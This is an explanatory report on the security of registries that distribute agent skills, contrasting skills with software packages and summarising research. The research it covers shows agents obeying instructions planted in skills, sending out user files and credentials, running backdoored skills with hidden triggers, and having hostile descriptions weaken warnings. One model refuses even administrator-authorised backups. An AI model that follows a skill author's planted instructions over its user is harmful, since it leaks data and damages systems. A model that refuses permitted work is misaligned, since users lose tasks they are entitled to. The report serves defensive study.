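# Security of shared registries that distribute natural-language instructions to AI agents

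## What agent skills and skill registries are

An agent skill is a folder of plain-language instructions, often with a few scripts, that an AI agent loads for a particular kind of task. People share skills through skill registries, which are public services that host or index them for users and agents to find and install. Programmers have long shared software libraries in much the same way, but a skill consists largely of plain-language text that a language model acts on. The security problem is how to let strangers publish skills without giving them control of the computers of people who install them.

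An agent here is a language model that acts on a user's behalf through tools such as a terminal, a file system and the web. The model only produces text. When that text contains a tool call, such as a request to open a file or run a command, a surrounding program carries it out and returns the result to the model, which then produces the next step. That program normally runs under the user's account, so the agent can access whatever the user can unless someone has set limits on it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works this way, as does OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent with a large public registry.

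### Inside a skill folder

Agent Skills' *Specification*, which defines the format, requires only one file, a text file called SKILL.md. The file begins with a short block of labelled fields. Two of them, the name and the description, are mandatory. The name can have up to 64 characters (lowercase letters, digits and hyphens) and must match the name of the folder. The description can have up to 1,024 characters and should cover what the skill does and when an agent should use it. The instructions come after the fields. The format sets no rules for them, so the author can write whatever helps an agent do the task.

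The author may place any other files alongside SKILL.md. By convention, a scripts folder holds programs the agent can run, a references folder holds further documents it can read, and an assets folder holds templates, images and data. Optional fields in SKILL.md cover the licence, the software the skill needs, free-form extra data, and a list of tools the skill may use without further approval. The tool list is experimental, and support for it varies between agents.

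The specification has no field for a signature or a verified publisher. It lists an author's name and a version number only as examples of free-form data, where an author can enter anything. The project's validator checks only that the fields are well formed and that the names follow the rules.

### One skill, from search to use

Suppose an office manager wants an agent to turn her receipts into an expense report every month. She uses OpenClaw, so she searches its registry, ClawHub, for "expense report" and gets a ranked list of skills. Stars and downloads help determine the ranking, according to OpenClaw's documentation. She picks a skill called monthly-expense-report, looks at its page, which summarises the latest security scan, and installs it with one command. According to the registry's manual, *ClawHub*, the command puts the skill into the agent's workspace and records its source so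 that an update command can fetch newer versions from there. The new skill is available in the next session she starts.

She now has a folder containing a SKILL.md with the steps (read each receipt, note the date and amount, assign a category, add up, fill in the template), a list of expense categories, a separate file of rules for foreign travel, a small script that computes the totals, and the template. Almost none of this reaches the model at first, because agents load skills in stages to save room in the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. The format's website, Agent Skills, calls these stages discovery, activation and execution.

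At startup, the agent puts only the name and description of each installed skill into its system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the user's first message. These take up about 100 tokens per skill (a token is a word or part of one), so a user can keep many skills installed. If a stranger wrote a skill, their description is in the system prompt of every session, including sessions unrelated to that skill.

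When the manager types "prepare the September expense report", her request matches the description, so the agent reads all of SKILL.md into its context. The specification recommends keeping this text below 5,000 tokens. The instructions mention the file that lists the categories, so the agent opens it too. The agent leaves the travel rules unread on the disk because nobody travelled abroad in September. Then it runs the script.

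Anthropic's developer documentation, *Agent Skills*, follows a skill for PDF files through the same sequence. It adds that only a script's output enters the context, never its code, so the model normally runs a program it has not read. What that program can access depends on the product. Skills run through Anthropic's API get a closed container without network access, whereas in Claude Code they have the same network access as any other program on the user's computer.

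### Prompt injection

The model receives the system prompt, the user's request, the skill, the receipts and the script's output as one sequence of text. Developers train models to give the operator's and the user's words more weight than words found in a document, but this training produces only a tendency, and nothing in the text enforces it. Prompt injection exploits this weakness. It is text from an untrusted source that a model follows as if it were an instruction from its user or operator. For example, one of the manager's receipts might contain a sentence asking the model to do something she never wanted. If the model complies, it uses her permissions to do what the receipt's author asked.

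Skills fit this definition awkwardly, since a user who installs one wants the model to obey its text. Vercel, the company that runs the skills.sh directory, describes skills as "prompt injections by design" in *Building a self-driving skills.sh leaderboard*. A filter that flagged all text giving instructions to a model would flag every skill. Whoever checks a skill therefore has to judge the purpose of its instructions, which is much harder than detecting them.

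A skill written without malicious intent can also expose an agent to prompt injection. Anthropic singles out skills that fetch data from external URLs, because the fetched page may contain malicious instructions and can change after someone has reviewed the skill and found nothing wrong.

### Package registries and skill registries

Skill registries borrow from older registries for software packages, such as npm for the programming language JavaScript and PyPI for Python. Package registries distribute software libraries that developers build into their own programs. An author uploads a numbered version of a library, and a developer who wants it names it in a command or a project file. An installer on the developer's machine then requests a suitable version from the registry, downloads and unpacks the archive, and does the same for every other library that the first one depends on. A lock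 file usually records the exact versions so that a colleague can reproduce the installation. The library's code runs when the developer's program calls it, although some packages also run code during installation.

ClawHub follows this pattern closely. It stores the files itself, in numbered versions with a changelog, and its command-line tool keeps a lock file. Anyone with a GitHub account that meets ClawHub's minimum age can publish. ClawHub runs automated checks on published skills. If the checks hold back a release, it can disappear from the public catalogue and become unavailable to install, though its owner can still see it. Moderators can also hide skills and ban accounts. Because users download ClawHub's own copy, hiding a skill also prevents new installations through ClawHub.

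Other services, such as skills.rest and skillsmp.com, index skills in public GitHub repositories without hosting any themselves. For example, skillsmp.com lists OpenClaw's *ClawHub CLI*, a skill that teaches an agent to use ClawHub's command-line tool, and shows the text of its SKILL.md, apparently taken from OpenClaw's repository. An index can steer people towards or away from a skill, but the repository's owner controls the files.

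skills.sh belongs with the indexes, though skills get onto it by an unusual route. Vercel launched it together with a command-line installer as a directory and leaderboard for skills. An author puts a skill in a GitHub repository and submits it to nobody. When a user installs the skill with Vercel's tool, the tool reports the installation anonymously, and the skill appears on the leaderboard, which ranks skills by such reports. "It's a leaderboard, not a registry", in Vercel's own words, but people use it to find and install skills, so it counts as a registry in the sense used here.

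The same reports trigger vetting. For each one, skills.sh compares a hash of the skill's folder (a short fingerprint computed from the contents) with the hash of the version last reviewed. If the two differ, Claude, Anthropic's language model, reads the text files in the folder and judges the skill safe or suspicious. The site drops suspicious skills from its rankings and search results but keeps their pages reachable by direct link, under a warning. Under this design, the first person to install a new skill does so before it is reviewed. The files of a suspicious skill also stay on GitHub, from which the installer fetches them. skills.sh therefore sends users who have a problem with a skill to the author's repository. In its documentation, the site promises routine audits but declines to guarantee the security of any listed skill.

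Vercel's tool can also start an agent with a skill for a single session without installing the skill. It writes the skill to a temporary directory, which leaves no installed copy to inspect afterwards.

How many skills are there? Saha, Faghih and Feizi (2026), in *Under the Hood of SKILL.md*, give these figures for May 2026:

| Service | Skills accessible |
| - | - |
| LobeHub | 288,000 |
| skills.sh | 91,000 |
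| ClawHub | 64,000 |
| SkillsDirectory | 36,000 |

The rows cannot be added to get a total number of skills, because one skill can appear on several services, or several times on the same one. Vercel had to build a process to merge duplicate entries created when authors rename or reorganise their repositories. In an undated post, Vercel reports a little over 45,000 unique skills on skills.sh, about half the number Saha and colleagues list. Growth between the two counts or different counting methods could explain the gap.

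Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026) reports a much larger number of published skills, 1 million, and nearly 280 million installations. The announcement gives no method for these totals, and Cornelißen's *Agent Skills wechseln zur Linux Foundation* (2026) notes that outsiders cannot check them. The rough scale still seems reliable. LobeHub's catalogue alone is far too long for a small staff to read carefully, so every large registry has to automate at least the first review.

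### Origin and governance of the format

Anthropic developed skills while working on Claude Code. According to the company, the agent was already good at general office work, but it often did not know the steps that a particular business task required. Anthropic introduced the format on 16 October 2025 in *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills*. Within weeks, developers had put thousands of skills on GitHub and written loaders for competing coding agents such as Codex and Cursor. On 18 December, Anthropic published the format as an open standard. More than 70 agent platforms have since adopted it, including ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, so a single malicious skill can now harm users of many products.

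On 22 October 2026 Anthropic gave the Agent Skills standard to the Agentic AI Foundation, a body under the Linux Foundation that Anthropic had founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block. The foundation already oversaw the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. It announced Agent Skills as one of four new projects that day (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). Anthropic transferred the name and logo, the GitHub organisation and the web domain, but no registry. Engineers from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and other companies maintain the standard as individuals. The foundation can decide what a SKILL.md must contain, but it does not run ClawHub or skills.sh, and the transfer gives it no say in what they list.

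The standard specifies little, which matters for security because it leaves questions such as who published a skill, or which version a user has, to each registry and each agent. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, called the specification "deliciously tiny" when it came out, and also "quite heavily under-specified". Its brevity surely helped it spread. Anthropic has proposed a roadmap with versioned releases of the standard, a formal procedure for changes, and security guidance for people who write and install skills, but the roadmap has no timetable. Cornelißen notes that the specification still had no version number as of late October 2026. The maintainers' decisions will also affect Agent Plugins, a packaging standard that Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and two other companies drew up in 2026, because it uses the SKILL.md format for the skills it contains.

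### The assumed attacker

The attacker assumed in this report can publish or alter a skill but controls neither the registry nor the model. Publishing on ClawHub requires only a GitHub account of sufficient age, and the people behind the ClawHavoc campaign needed only a place in a registry to reach their victims.

Saha and colleagues define a version of this attacker for their experiments who can submit a new skill or change one he already controls. He cannot change other people's skills, the registry's servers, the agent's underlying model or users' requests. In most of their tests he does not know the internal settings of the search engine or the scanner, but he can observe search rankings, scanner verdicts and agents' behaviour, as any user can, so he can revise a skill and try again. They write the modified skill as *x* + *δ*, where *x* is the original text and *δ* is the attacker's own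 wording.

They restrict the attacker to the text of SKILL.md to isolate what words alone can do. A real attacker can also put scripts, documents and images in the folder, or may take over an honest author's account and alter a skill that people have already installed and trust. Anthropic anticipated such attackers from the beginning. In its October 2025 post, it warned that a malicious skill could direct the agent to send data out or take unintended actions. It advised users to install skills only from trusted sources and to audit any others thoroughly, starting with every file in the folder.

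## How a skill differs from a software package as a security problem

Anthropic's advice to audit every file before installing a skill would suit a software package equally well. Package registries have dealt with hostile publishers for years, and developers defend against them with programs that analyse code, settings that block install scripts, databases of known flaws, and lists of exact dependencies. But a skill differs from a small package with a long manual in ways that weaken some of these defences. The table compares skills and packages on seven points, and on each, at least one familiar defence works less well for a skill.

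| Point | Software package | Skill |
| - | - | - |
| What runs | Code with fixed semantics | Text that a model interprets, sometimes with code |
| When it acts | At installation, or when a program imports and calls it | Whenever a task matches its description |
| Whose authority it uses | That of the account running the installer or program | That of the agent, normally everything the user can reach |
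| Instructions and data | Separable by established methods | One sequence of text without an enforced boundary |
| What the description does | Informs a person choosing a library | Enters the model's context and steers the agent |
| How it declares dependencies | In a list that an installer resolves | Often in a link or a sentence |
| Whether behaviour repeats | Largely, given the same system and input | Varies between models and between runs |

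### Text that a model interprets

The rules of a programming language determine what each statement in a program does, so an analyser can reason about a package without running it. Taint analysis, a common technique, looks for sources (where sensitive or untrusted data enters a program), sinks (calls that can do damage with such data, for example by running a command) and sanitizers (checks that make the data harmless). It reports every path from a source to a sink that bypasses the sanitizers. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, applied the technique to ClawHub. Of the 48,682 skills there in March 2026, 44.3% contained executable code. The rest were pure prose, which taint analysis cannot analyse.

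Even a skill with scripts is only part of a program. A developer writes and reviews the calls to a library, but an agent writes the calls to a skill's scripts as it works, taking the arguments from the user's request or from documents it has just read. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) observes that skills have no formal interface contract. Skill developers don't declare what must be true before a skill runs, what will be true afterwards, or what side effects to expect. A reviewer can therefore check the code only against a prose description of its purpose.

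How an agent handles the same text also depends on the model, so a skill can be harmless with one model and dangerous with another. Li and colleagues planted hostile values in documents that an agent processed with a skill. In a pilot on 18 skills, GPT-4o mini tended to rewrite natural-language values such as city names, which made them harmless, but passed on URLs and dates unchanged. An explicit instruction in the planted text overrode the rewriting. The larger GPT-4o, which they tried on five of the skills, refused values that were recognisably code but not values that resembled ordinary arguments. Both models date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence of how often a current agent would fail.

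This variation makes execution tests, in which a registry runs a submission in isolation and records what it does, less reliable. Suppose an agent obeys a malicious sentence in one run out of twenty, and the runs are independent. The chance of twenty clean runs is then 0.95^20, or about 36%, and a tester needs 59 runs to push the chance of missing the behaviour below 5%. Even then, the result applies only to the model tested. Pinning, which fixes an installation to one version of a skill, does not solve this problem, because an unchanged skill can behave differently after a model update.

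### Timing and the description

Installing a skill is in one respect safer than installing a package. npm can run a package's install script before anyone calls the library, whereas agent programs such as Claude Code do not run a skill's installer automatically, as Li and colleagues point out. Package users can switch install scripts off, however, and a library then does nothing until a program imports it.

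Disabling installers gives little protection against risky skills, however, because the agent reads SKILL.md each time it uses a skill and may turn the commands there into tool calls. Li and colleagues searched installers and SKILL.md files for risky installation steps, such as downloading a program and running it without inspecting it. After correcting for false matches, they estimated that about 40 skills had such steps in an installer and about 910 had them in SKILL.md. A scanner designed for install scripts would therefore miss most of them. These figures measure exposure rather than harm, since a command in SKILL.md runs only if the model issues it, and many legitimate developers recommend the same risky steps for installing their software.

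A skill's description determines when an agent uses it, so instead of imitating a popular name, an attacker can write a broad description that could bring the skill into many tasks. Package names are unique within npm, so the registry can compare each new name with well-known ones and block obvious lookalikes. Skill names, by contrast, are often duplicated. Jia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Skills Are Not Islands*, analysed 1.43 million skills listed by the index SkillsMP and found that 58.73% shared a name with at least one other entry. Nearly all the shared names belonged to skills with different contents.

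*Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the same weakness in tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol. The model reads a tool's description as trusted context, which allows a class of attack with "no analogue in traditional software". A skill's description reaches the model even more directly because it is part of the system prompt. Saha and colleagues add that the registry is exposed too, because it uses descriptions to decide which skills to show people. A skill registry therefore has to vet descriptions as carefully as instructions, whereas a misleading description on a package page is mainly a problem of false advertising.

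### Borrowed authority

Most operating systems decide whether a program may open a file by checking which account the program runs under. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, call this ambient authority, meaning that a program exercises the authority without selecting it. Under Unix file permissions, for example, a program requests a file without presenting a credential. A component in such a system can use every permission its host holds, whether or not its job requires it.

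*How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the concept to skills. An installed skill can reach the environment variables, configuration files and network connections available to the agent's process, without anyone authorising access to each credential separately. A script in the skill has this access directly. A skill without scripts has no process of its own, so it relies on the agent to act. This undermines security software that looks for unfamiliar programs opening sensitive files, because the program opening the file is the agent, which the user started and which routinely opens files.

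In security, a confused deputy is a trusted program that misuses its authority on someone else's behalf. The term dates from 1988, when Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* described how a compiler had destroyed billing records at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. The compiler had permission to write to its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. The billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The operating system checked that the compiler could write there and let it overwrite the records.

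Hardy could not blame any single piece of code. The compiler had authority from two sources and no way to specify which one applied to a particular file. His remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a resource and carries permission to use it. To choose an output file, the user would have had to supply a capability for it, and he had none for the billing file.

An agent is in the compiler's position, but more parties can direct it. It acts with the user's authority and reads text from the user, the skill's author and whoever wrote the documents it opens. Hardy distinguishes the confused deputy from the Trojan horse, a program that abuses the authority a user gives it by running it. A malicious script in a skill is a Trojan horse. If the malicious instructions are in the text of SKILL.md, the agent becomes a confused deputy and uses the permissions the manager gave it for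 her expense report to serve a stranger.

An honest skill can lead to the same result. Li and colleagues describe a travel skill whose SKILL.md tells the agent to insert details such as the destination city into a command. An attacker who can get the agent to read an email may be able to place code in the city field without publishing or altering a skill. The researchers tested this class of attack on 200 skills that their static analysis had flagged, with GPT-4o mini as the agent. The planted code ran in 97 cases. In 95 of them, the agent's own shell (the program that interprets typed commands) ran it before the skill started. When they repeated the 97 cases with the skills unchanged but with a tool that starts a program directly and passes its arguments as plain text, the code ran in only 10. Manual review had cleared 56 of the 97 skills of the suspected flaw, so even perfect vetting of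 skill code would have left their users exposed.

Databases once had a similar problem, SQL injection, in which an attacker typed a command into a form field and the database executed it. Developers solved it with parameterised queries, which separate commands from values so that the database never executes a value. A model has no such separation, because it predicts each token from all the text before it. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" in his December 2025 post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, and doubts that prompt injection will ever have an equally complete remedy. Marking untrusted text can reduce the risk. Lists of forbidden phrases are less promising, because an attacker can keep rephrasing.

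The post recommends fixed safeguards outside the model that constrain what the system can do. It cites a proposal to reduce a model's privileges to those of whoever supplied the text it is processing. This works well for incoming email. If it were applied strictly to skills, the agent would lose the user's permissions as soon as it read a stranger's SKILL.md, and most useful skills would stop working. Someone therefore has to decide which permissions each skill needs, a decision package registries have mostly left to developers.

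### Dependencies in prose

Tools can use an npm package's dependency files to produce a software bill of materials, an inventory of components that an auditor can check against databases of known flaws. Skill authors instead tend to mention a dependency in a sentence, a link or an example command. Jia and colleagues found that 36.60% of skills depended on another skill, a package or an outside service, but only 1.40% had fields suited to declaring dependencies.

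Tools designed for packages do poorly at identifying the dependencies of skills. Jia and colleagues tested five inventory generators on 500 hand-labelled skills and scored them by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and false dependencies. The best generator scored 0.58 on package dependencies, and none could handle dependencies on skills or services. A DeepSeek language model with a fixed prompt scored 0.52 across all three dependency types. The team's own analyser, designed for skills, scored 0.95. It had the advantage of being tested on a benchmark the same team built, but the result suggests that most of the information the other tools missed is recoverable.

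Reading one skill's folder carefully is not enough, because skills bring in other skills. Jia and colleagues give the example of windows-95-web-designer, which declares no packages and depends directly on three skills. Those skills and their own dependencies lead to 1,754 packages, none of which a reviewer would find in the original folder.

Where conventional dependency checks work, they raise many alerts that matter little. Li and colleagues could determine exact dependency versions for 3,128 skills, and 1,555 of these, about half, depended on a version with a publicly known flaw. Input from the agent could reach the vulnerable function in only 47 of the 1,555 (3.0%). The researchers also tried to exploit selected flaws in a test environment, and succeeded with 21 of 22 in the skills' own code and none of 14 in dependencies. These sets were small and hand-picked, and earlier research on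 ordinary packages had also found that many known flaws can't be reached. Still, a registry that ranks skills by the number of dependency alerts would misdirect its reviewers.

A skill with no bad dependencies of its own can also introduce one into a user's project. *Trust Me, Import This* (2026) demonstrates that a malicious skill can steer which packages a coding agent chooses when it writes software. An inventory of the skill cannot reveal the hostile package, but a package scanner run on the finished project might.

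### The same theft in a package and in a skill

Suppose a developer keeps the keys she uses to log in to a cloud provider in a file on her computer, and an attacker wants them. He publishes a small npm package for formatting dates and includes an install script. When she installs the package, npm runs the script under her account, and the script sends the contents of the key file to the attacker's server.

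A code analyser has plenty of evidence here. The package's manifest names a script that runs at installation, and a date formatter has little need for one. The script contains calls that read a file and send data over the network, with data flowing from the first to the second. The attacker can disguise these calls, but heavy disguise is suspicious, and the script must eventually make them. A tester who installs the package on an isolated machine with dummy keys will probably record the theft on the first attempt, unless the script recognises the test.

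In the second version, the attacker publishes a website deployment skill whose folder contains only SKILL.md. Most of the steps are sensible, but one, presented as troubleshooting, has the agent send account details to an outside address. If the model complies, the agent reads the keys with its ordinary file tool and sends them with its ordinary web tool. The code analyser reports nothing because the folder contains no code and the two harmful calls do not exist until the agent makes them. A rule that flags any mention of credentials would also flag legitimate deployment skills that need to mention them. A scanner based on a language model can assess whether troubleshooting requires the keys, but only with some knowledge of deployment.

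The attack is less reliable as a skill than as a package, because the agent may refuse, ask the user for confirmation or never reach the troubleshooting step, whereas npm runs an enabled install script every time. A sandbox that blocked access to the key file and to unknown addresses would stop the theft in both cases.

Real malicious skills often lie between these two extremes. *MALSKILLS* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) describes one that poses as a troubleshooting aid for server operations. SKILL.md instructs the agent to prepare a diagnostic bundle, a configuration file adds the user's cloud keys to the bundle and supplies an upload address, and a script sends everything to that address. Each file on its own could belong to a legitimate tool. *From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang et al., 2026) reports a similar split in a skill for editing presentations. Its instructions require a backup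 after each edit, and the backup script uploads the user's file to a third party's server. Legitimate skills often upload files, so a rule against uploading would produce many false alarms. Both teams built scanners that trace data across prose and code together.

Chen and colleagues examined 17,022 skills and found 520 that leaked credentials. They had to read text and code together to detect 76.3% of the cases, and only 3.1% arose from prose alone. Most of the leaks came from careless authors, so the proportions may differ for deliberate theft. Li and colleagues cite a study that located 84.2% of malicious behaviour in SKILL.md. Code analysis fails most clearly on skills that contain no code, but a scanner that reads text and code separately will also miss problems in many skills that contain both.

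### How much of this is new

Most attacks on skill registries are familiar from package registries. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) lists malicious publication, lookalike names, code that runs at installation and the takeover of maintainers' accounts among long-standing attacks on packages. It cites a manual analysis of 174 malicious packages from npm, PyPI and RubyGems, the registry for Ruby. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) cites another study, which identified 339 malicious packages in the same three registries. All these methods, and hostile updates to software that people already trust, work on skills without any trick involving a language model.

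Bundled malware also poses the same problem in a skill as in a package. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a calculator skill whose script gives an attacker remote control of the user's computer. A package could have carried the same script, and a package scanner would have had the same chance of finding it.

Liu and colleagues see two main differences between skills and other kinds of extension: skills run with privileges the user has already granted, so an attacker needs no exploit, and they allow attacks through instructions as well as code. The privilege argument is weak for packages, because an npm install script also runs with the user's permissions, as does a library once the user's program calls it. An agent may have access to more than a build script does, including the user's mail, documents and browser, but that only affects how much an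 attacker can reach.

Browser and editor extensions are closer to skills in the privileges they have. They stay installed, run inside a program that has access to the user's accounts or files, and respond to events such as a page opening. Liu and colleagues cite earlier studies that found thousands of browser extensions secretly sending out user data and showed how a malicious extension for the editor VS Code could run an attacker's code. Browsers also set an example worth copying by making each extension declare the permissions it wants and withholding the rest. The optional tool list in SKILL.md does almost the opposite, since it waives approval for the tools listed.

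Attacks through instructions have no such close precedent. *ClawHub Security Signals* calls the research on package malware "necessary context but not a sufficient model", because the danger in a skill can lie in its instructions, the conditions that trigger it, or a mismatch between its purpose and its behaviour. A package's README file can also tell people to run a risky command, and some of them will, but a person usually reads a README once and may grow suspicious. An agent reads SKILL.md at every use and can act on it within seconds.

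Software packages can expose an agent to the same problem. A coding agent that reads a README while choosing a library is taking in a stranger's text, with the same permissions and the same susceptibility to instructions in that text as when it reads a skill. If everyone abandoned skills and went back to packages, agents would still read the documentation. Skills make the exposure routine because their whole purpose is to supply text for an agent to follow.

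Skills differ from packages in kind in three ways: a model interprets what the author wrote, no boundary separates instructions from data, and the description steers the agent. Package registries have no tested defence against any of these, and a tidier format would not remove them. A skill's behaviour also varies because a model interprets it, but for a tester this is a difference of degree, since package malware can also behave differently from one machine to the next. Timing and authority are also differences of degree, and extensions are already close to skills on both. Dependencies are the easiest of the seven differences to address. Jia and colleagues recommend a manifest that lists skills, packages and services separately, with the source and version of each, and the maintainers of the standard could add one without any advance in language models.

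## Experiments on agents and on registry search

An attack that relies on wording succeeds only if the attacker's skill appears in search results, is chosen over competing skills, and gets the agent to follow its instructions. Researchers have tested each of these steps in the laboratory, mostly by altering benign skills. They have studied whether the agent follows the instructions most closely, because malicious instructions are harmless if the agent ignores them.

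### Whether agents obey a hostile skill

In *Agent Skills Enable a New Class of Realistic and Trivially Simple Prompt Injections*, Schmotz, Abdelnabi and Andriushchenko (2025) made Claude Code leak a presentation by adding one line to a skill. Eight days after Anthropic introduced the skill format, they took the company's own skill for editing PowerPoint files and added an instruction to run a backup script after every edit. The script uploaded the presentation to an outside server. When they told Claude Code to change a slide, it requested permission to run Python commands, and they chose the option that stops further requests. The upload script was also a Python command, so Claude Code ran it without asking and then reported that it had made a backup. The instruction worked equally well in the description and in the body of SKILL.md.

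Claude's web interface stopped the upload because it allowed outgoing traffic only to package managers. The researchers then changed the skill so that Claude ended its answer with a link that contained a password from the last slide and would leak it if the user clicked. They did not report the number of trials for either version, so the demonstration shows that the attack can work but not how often it succeeds.

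Four months later, *Skill-Inject* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. One of the four researchers works for Snyk, a company that sells security tools. They planted instructions in 23 skills and paired them with ordinary tasks, which gave 202 combinations. In 76 of these, the instruction was one that no agent should follow, such as to delete the user's files or encrypt them for ransom. In the other 126, it was ambiguous. For example, a backup to a named server may be company procedure or theft, depending on who owns the server.

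The agents were Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, each running its own maker's models, and every run took place in an isolated container. A separate language model then inspected the resulting files and the command log to decide whether the agent had carried out the planted instruction. In some runs of the ambiguous cases, the researchers added a rule to the system prompt that either forbade or authorised the action. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the agent complied, for the eight models with results in every column.

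| Model | Ambiguous, no rule | Ambiguous, forbidden | Ambiguous, authorised | Plainly harmful |
| - | - | - | - | - |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.6 | 56.8 | 85.6 | 62.2 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 59.7 | 25.9 | 53.2 | 42.7 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 57.6 | 45.3 | 74.8 | 68.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0 | 42.4 | 68.3 | 42.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32.4 | 24.5 | 30.9 | 46.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 30.2 | 6.5 | 21.6 | 18.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.6 | 7.2 | 1.4 | 15.9 |
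| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.6 | 2.9 | 12.2 | 8.5 |

These figures come from the detailed results. In their main text, Schmotz and colleagues give higher rates for the ambiguous cases without a rule, from 41% for Haiku 4.5 to 79% for Gemini 3 Flash, and don't explain the difference. Haiku has the lowest rate and Gemini 3 Flash the highest in both versions, so those two rankings are more trustworthy than any single percentage.

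Haiku's low rate partly reflects its weakness as an agent. It completed only 65% of the users' legitimate tasks, compared with 96% for Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The much older GPT-4 obeyed the injected instructions even less often, which Schmotz and colleagues attribute to a context window too short to hold many of the skill files. In *SkillHarm*, another benchmark of attacks through skills, many apparent attack failures occurred because the agent never engaged with the poisoned file, so a low attack success rate is evidence of resistance only if the agent read the instruction and declined it.

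Sonnet 4.5 followed plainly harmful instructions more often than ambiguous ones, perhaps because the harm, though unambiguous, was not always visible to the agent. In several of the examples, SKILL.md mentions only a backup or a file check, and the code that deletes files or downloads malware is in a script that the agent may run without reading.

Agents were more likely to carry out a harmful action when it was in a script than when the same kind of action was written as text in SKILL.md. The rates were 71.8% and 53.8% for ambiguous instructions, and 62.8% and 53.7% for plainly harmful actions. In *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap while building a collection of malicious skills. They kept a candidate only if the harm occurred when a real coding agent used the skill in a container. Of the candidates with hostile code, 94.5% passed, compared with 75.8% of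 those with hostile instructions. Their software revised its methods after failures, so neither figure is the success rate of a single attempt.

Some newer models may be more vulnerable to attacks hidden in instructions than to attacks hidden in code. *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-Session Attacks via Persistent Artifacts in Agent Skill Composition* (2026) also found code the most effective hiding place overall, but attacks on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded most often when hidden in instructions. Overall, an attacker who can add a script should still expect more success than one limited to prose, and a registry gains a lot from reviewing scripts carefully.

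### Warnings, descriptions and repeated attempts

A rule against the planted action made GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 much less likely to carry it out, but had almost no effect on Gemini 3 Pro. The experiment may understate what a good warning can do, because Schmotz and colleagues put every rule inside the same frame, which told the agent that the actions described below might seem ambiguous but were necessary. That wording suits a rule that authorises an action but makes a prohibition confusing. The experiment may also overstate how much warnings would help in practice, because its warnings named the type of action at issue, such as file transfers to unapproved destinations, and few companies could write a rule in advance for every trick.

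Opus 4.5 carried out authorised instructions in only 1.4% of runs, far fewer than when it had no rule. In one run it dismissed both the skill's instruction and the administrator's permission as parts of the same attack. This is safe, but a company that wants its documents on a backup server would find the agent useless for that task. The model could not check who wrote the permission, so it relied on how suspicious the text looked.

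An attacker can use the description to weaken a warning. Across three models, average compliance with the planted instruction was 46.8% without a warning and 26.1% with one. Adding one hostile sentence to the description raised compliance under the warning to 43.7%. The sentence thus cancelled most of the warning's effect, presumably because the description is also in the system prompt.

Attackers can also try more than once. Schmotz and colleagues put each of 36 plainly harmful instructions at five different places in its skill file and counted an attack as successful if the agent obeyed at least once. Sonnet 4.5 obeyed 66.7% of the instructions and Opus 4.5 obeyed 19.4%. If the five attempts were independent, each with the single-run rate in the table, the expected rates would be 1 − (1 − 0.463)^5, or about 96%, for Sonnet and about 58% for Opus. The comparison is rough because the table's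 rates come from a different set of instructions. Still, the observed rates are far enough below the expected ones to suggest that a model tends to treat a given instruction the same way wherever it appears in the file.

Tuning the attack seems to help more than repeating it. *SkillSecurer* (2026) reports that an attack called POISE succeeded in 89% of cases against GPT-5.2 in Codex, on 25 tasks from Skill-Inject. Schmotz and colleagues had measured 18% to 30% for the same model. *SkillSecurer* warns against comparing studies directly, and the POISE test covered only three categories of harm. But Schmotz and colleagues expected an attacker who optimised for one task and one agent to do much better than their simple insertions.

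### Skills with hidden triggers

Some malicious skills do harm only in response to particular requests. In *SkillTrojan*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) built skills whose scripts do their normal work but also run a concealed program when the user's request contains a phrase that the attacker chose. They tested agents on clinical questions that required querying a database of health records. With GPT-5.2, the concealed program ran for 97.2% of requests containing the phrase. With eight other models, it ran for between 26.7% and 74.7% of them.

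On requests without the phrase, GPT-5.2 answered 89.3% of questions correctly, compared with 73.0% when it had no skills installed, so users would have had a reason to recommend the skill. Feng and colleagues argue that refusal plays little part in such an attack, because the agent encounters only a normal workflow. They think success depends on whether the model completes the necessary tool calls, which would make capable models easier to attack. Their results support this only loosely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did slightly better than GPT-5.2 on the ordinary questions, yet the concealed program ran in only 64.2% of its triggered requests.

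*BadSkill* (2026) puts the trigger in a small machine-learning model bundled with the skill. The attacker trains this model to activate a hidden malicious function only for certain combinations of ordinary settings. In the best configuration, the function activated in an average of 99.5% of triggered requests across eight skills, and the model still handled other requests accurately. A reviewer who reads every line of text and code would not find the trigger, because it exists only in the model's numerical weights.

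The researchers supplied the trigger themselves, so both sets of rates apply only after it has appeared. Feng and colleagues assume the attacker has no access to the computer after installation, so he would have to pick a phrase that users type anyway. A rare phrase would make the skill harder to catch but also less profitable. The main consequence for vetting is that a skill can pass any number of trial runs that never include the trigger.

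### Results for newer models

Nobody seems to have published success rates for hostile skill files on a model released after mid-2026. Even *AutoRedClaw* (2026), an October study whose attack surfaces include skills, used GPT-5.4 in Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code. The nearest evidence for current models concerns other kinds of prompt injection.

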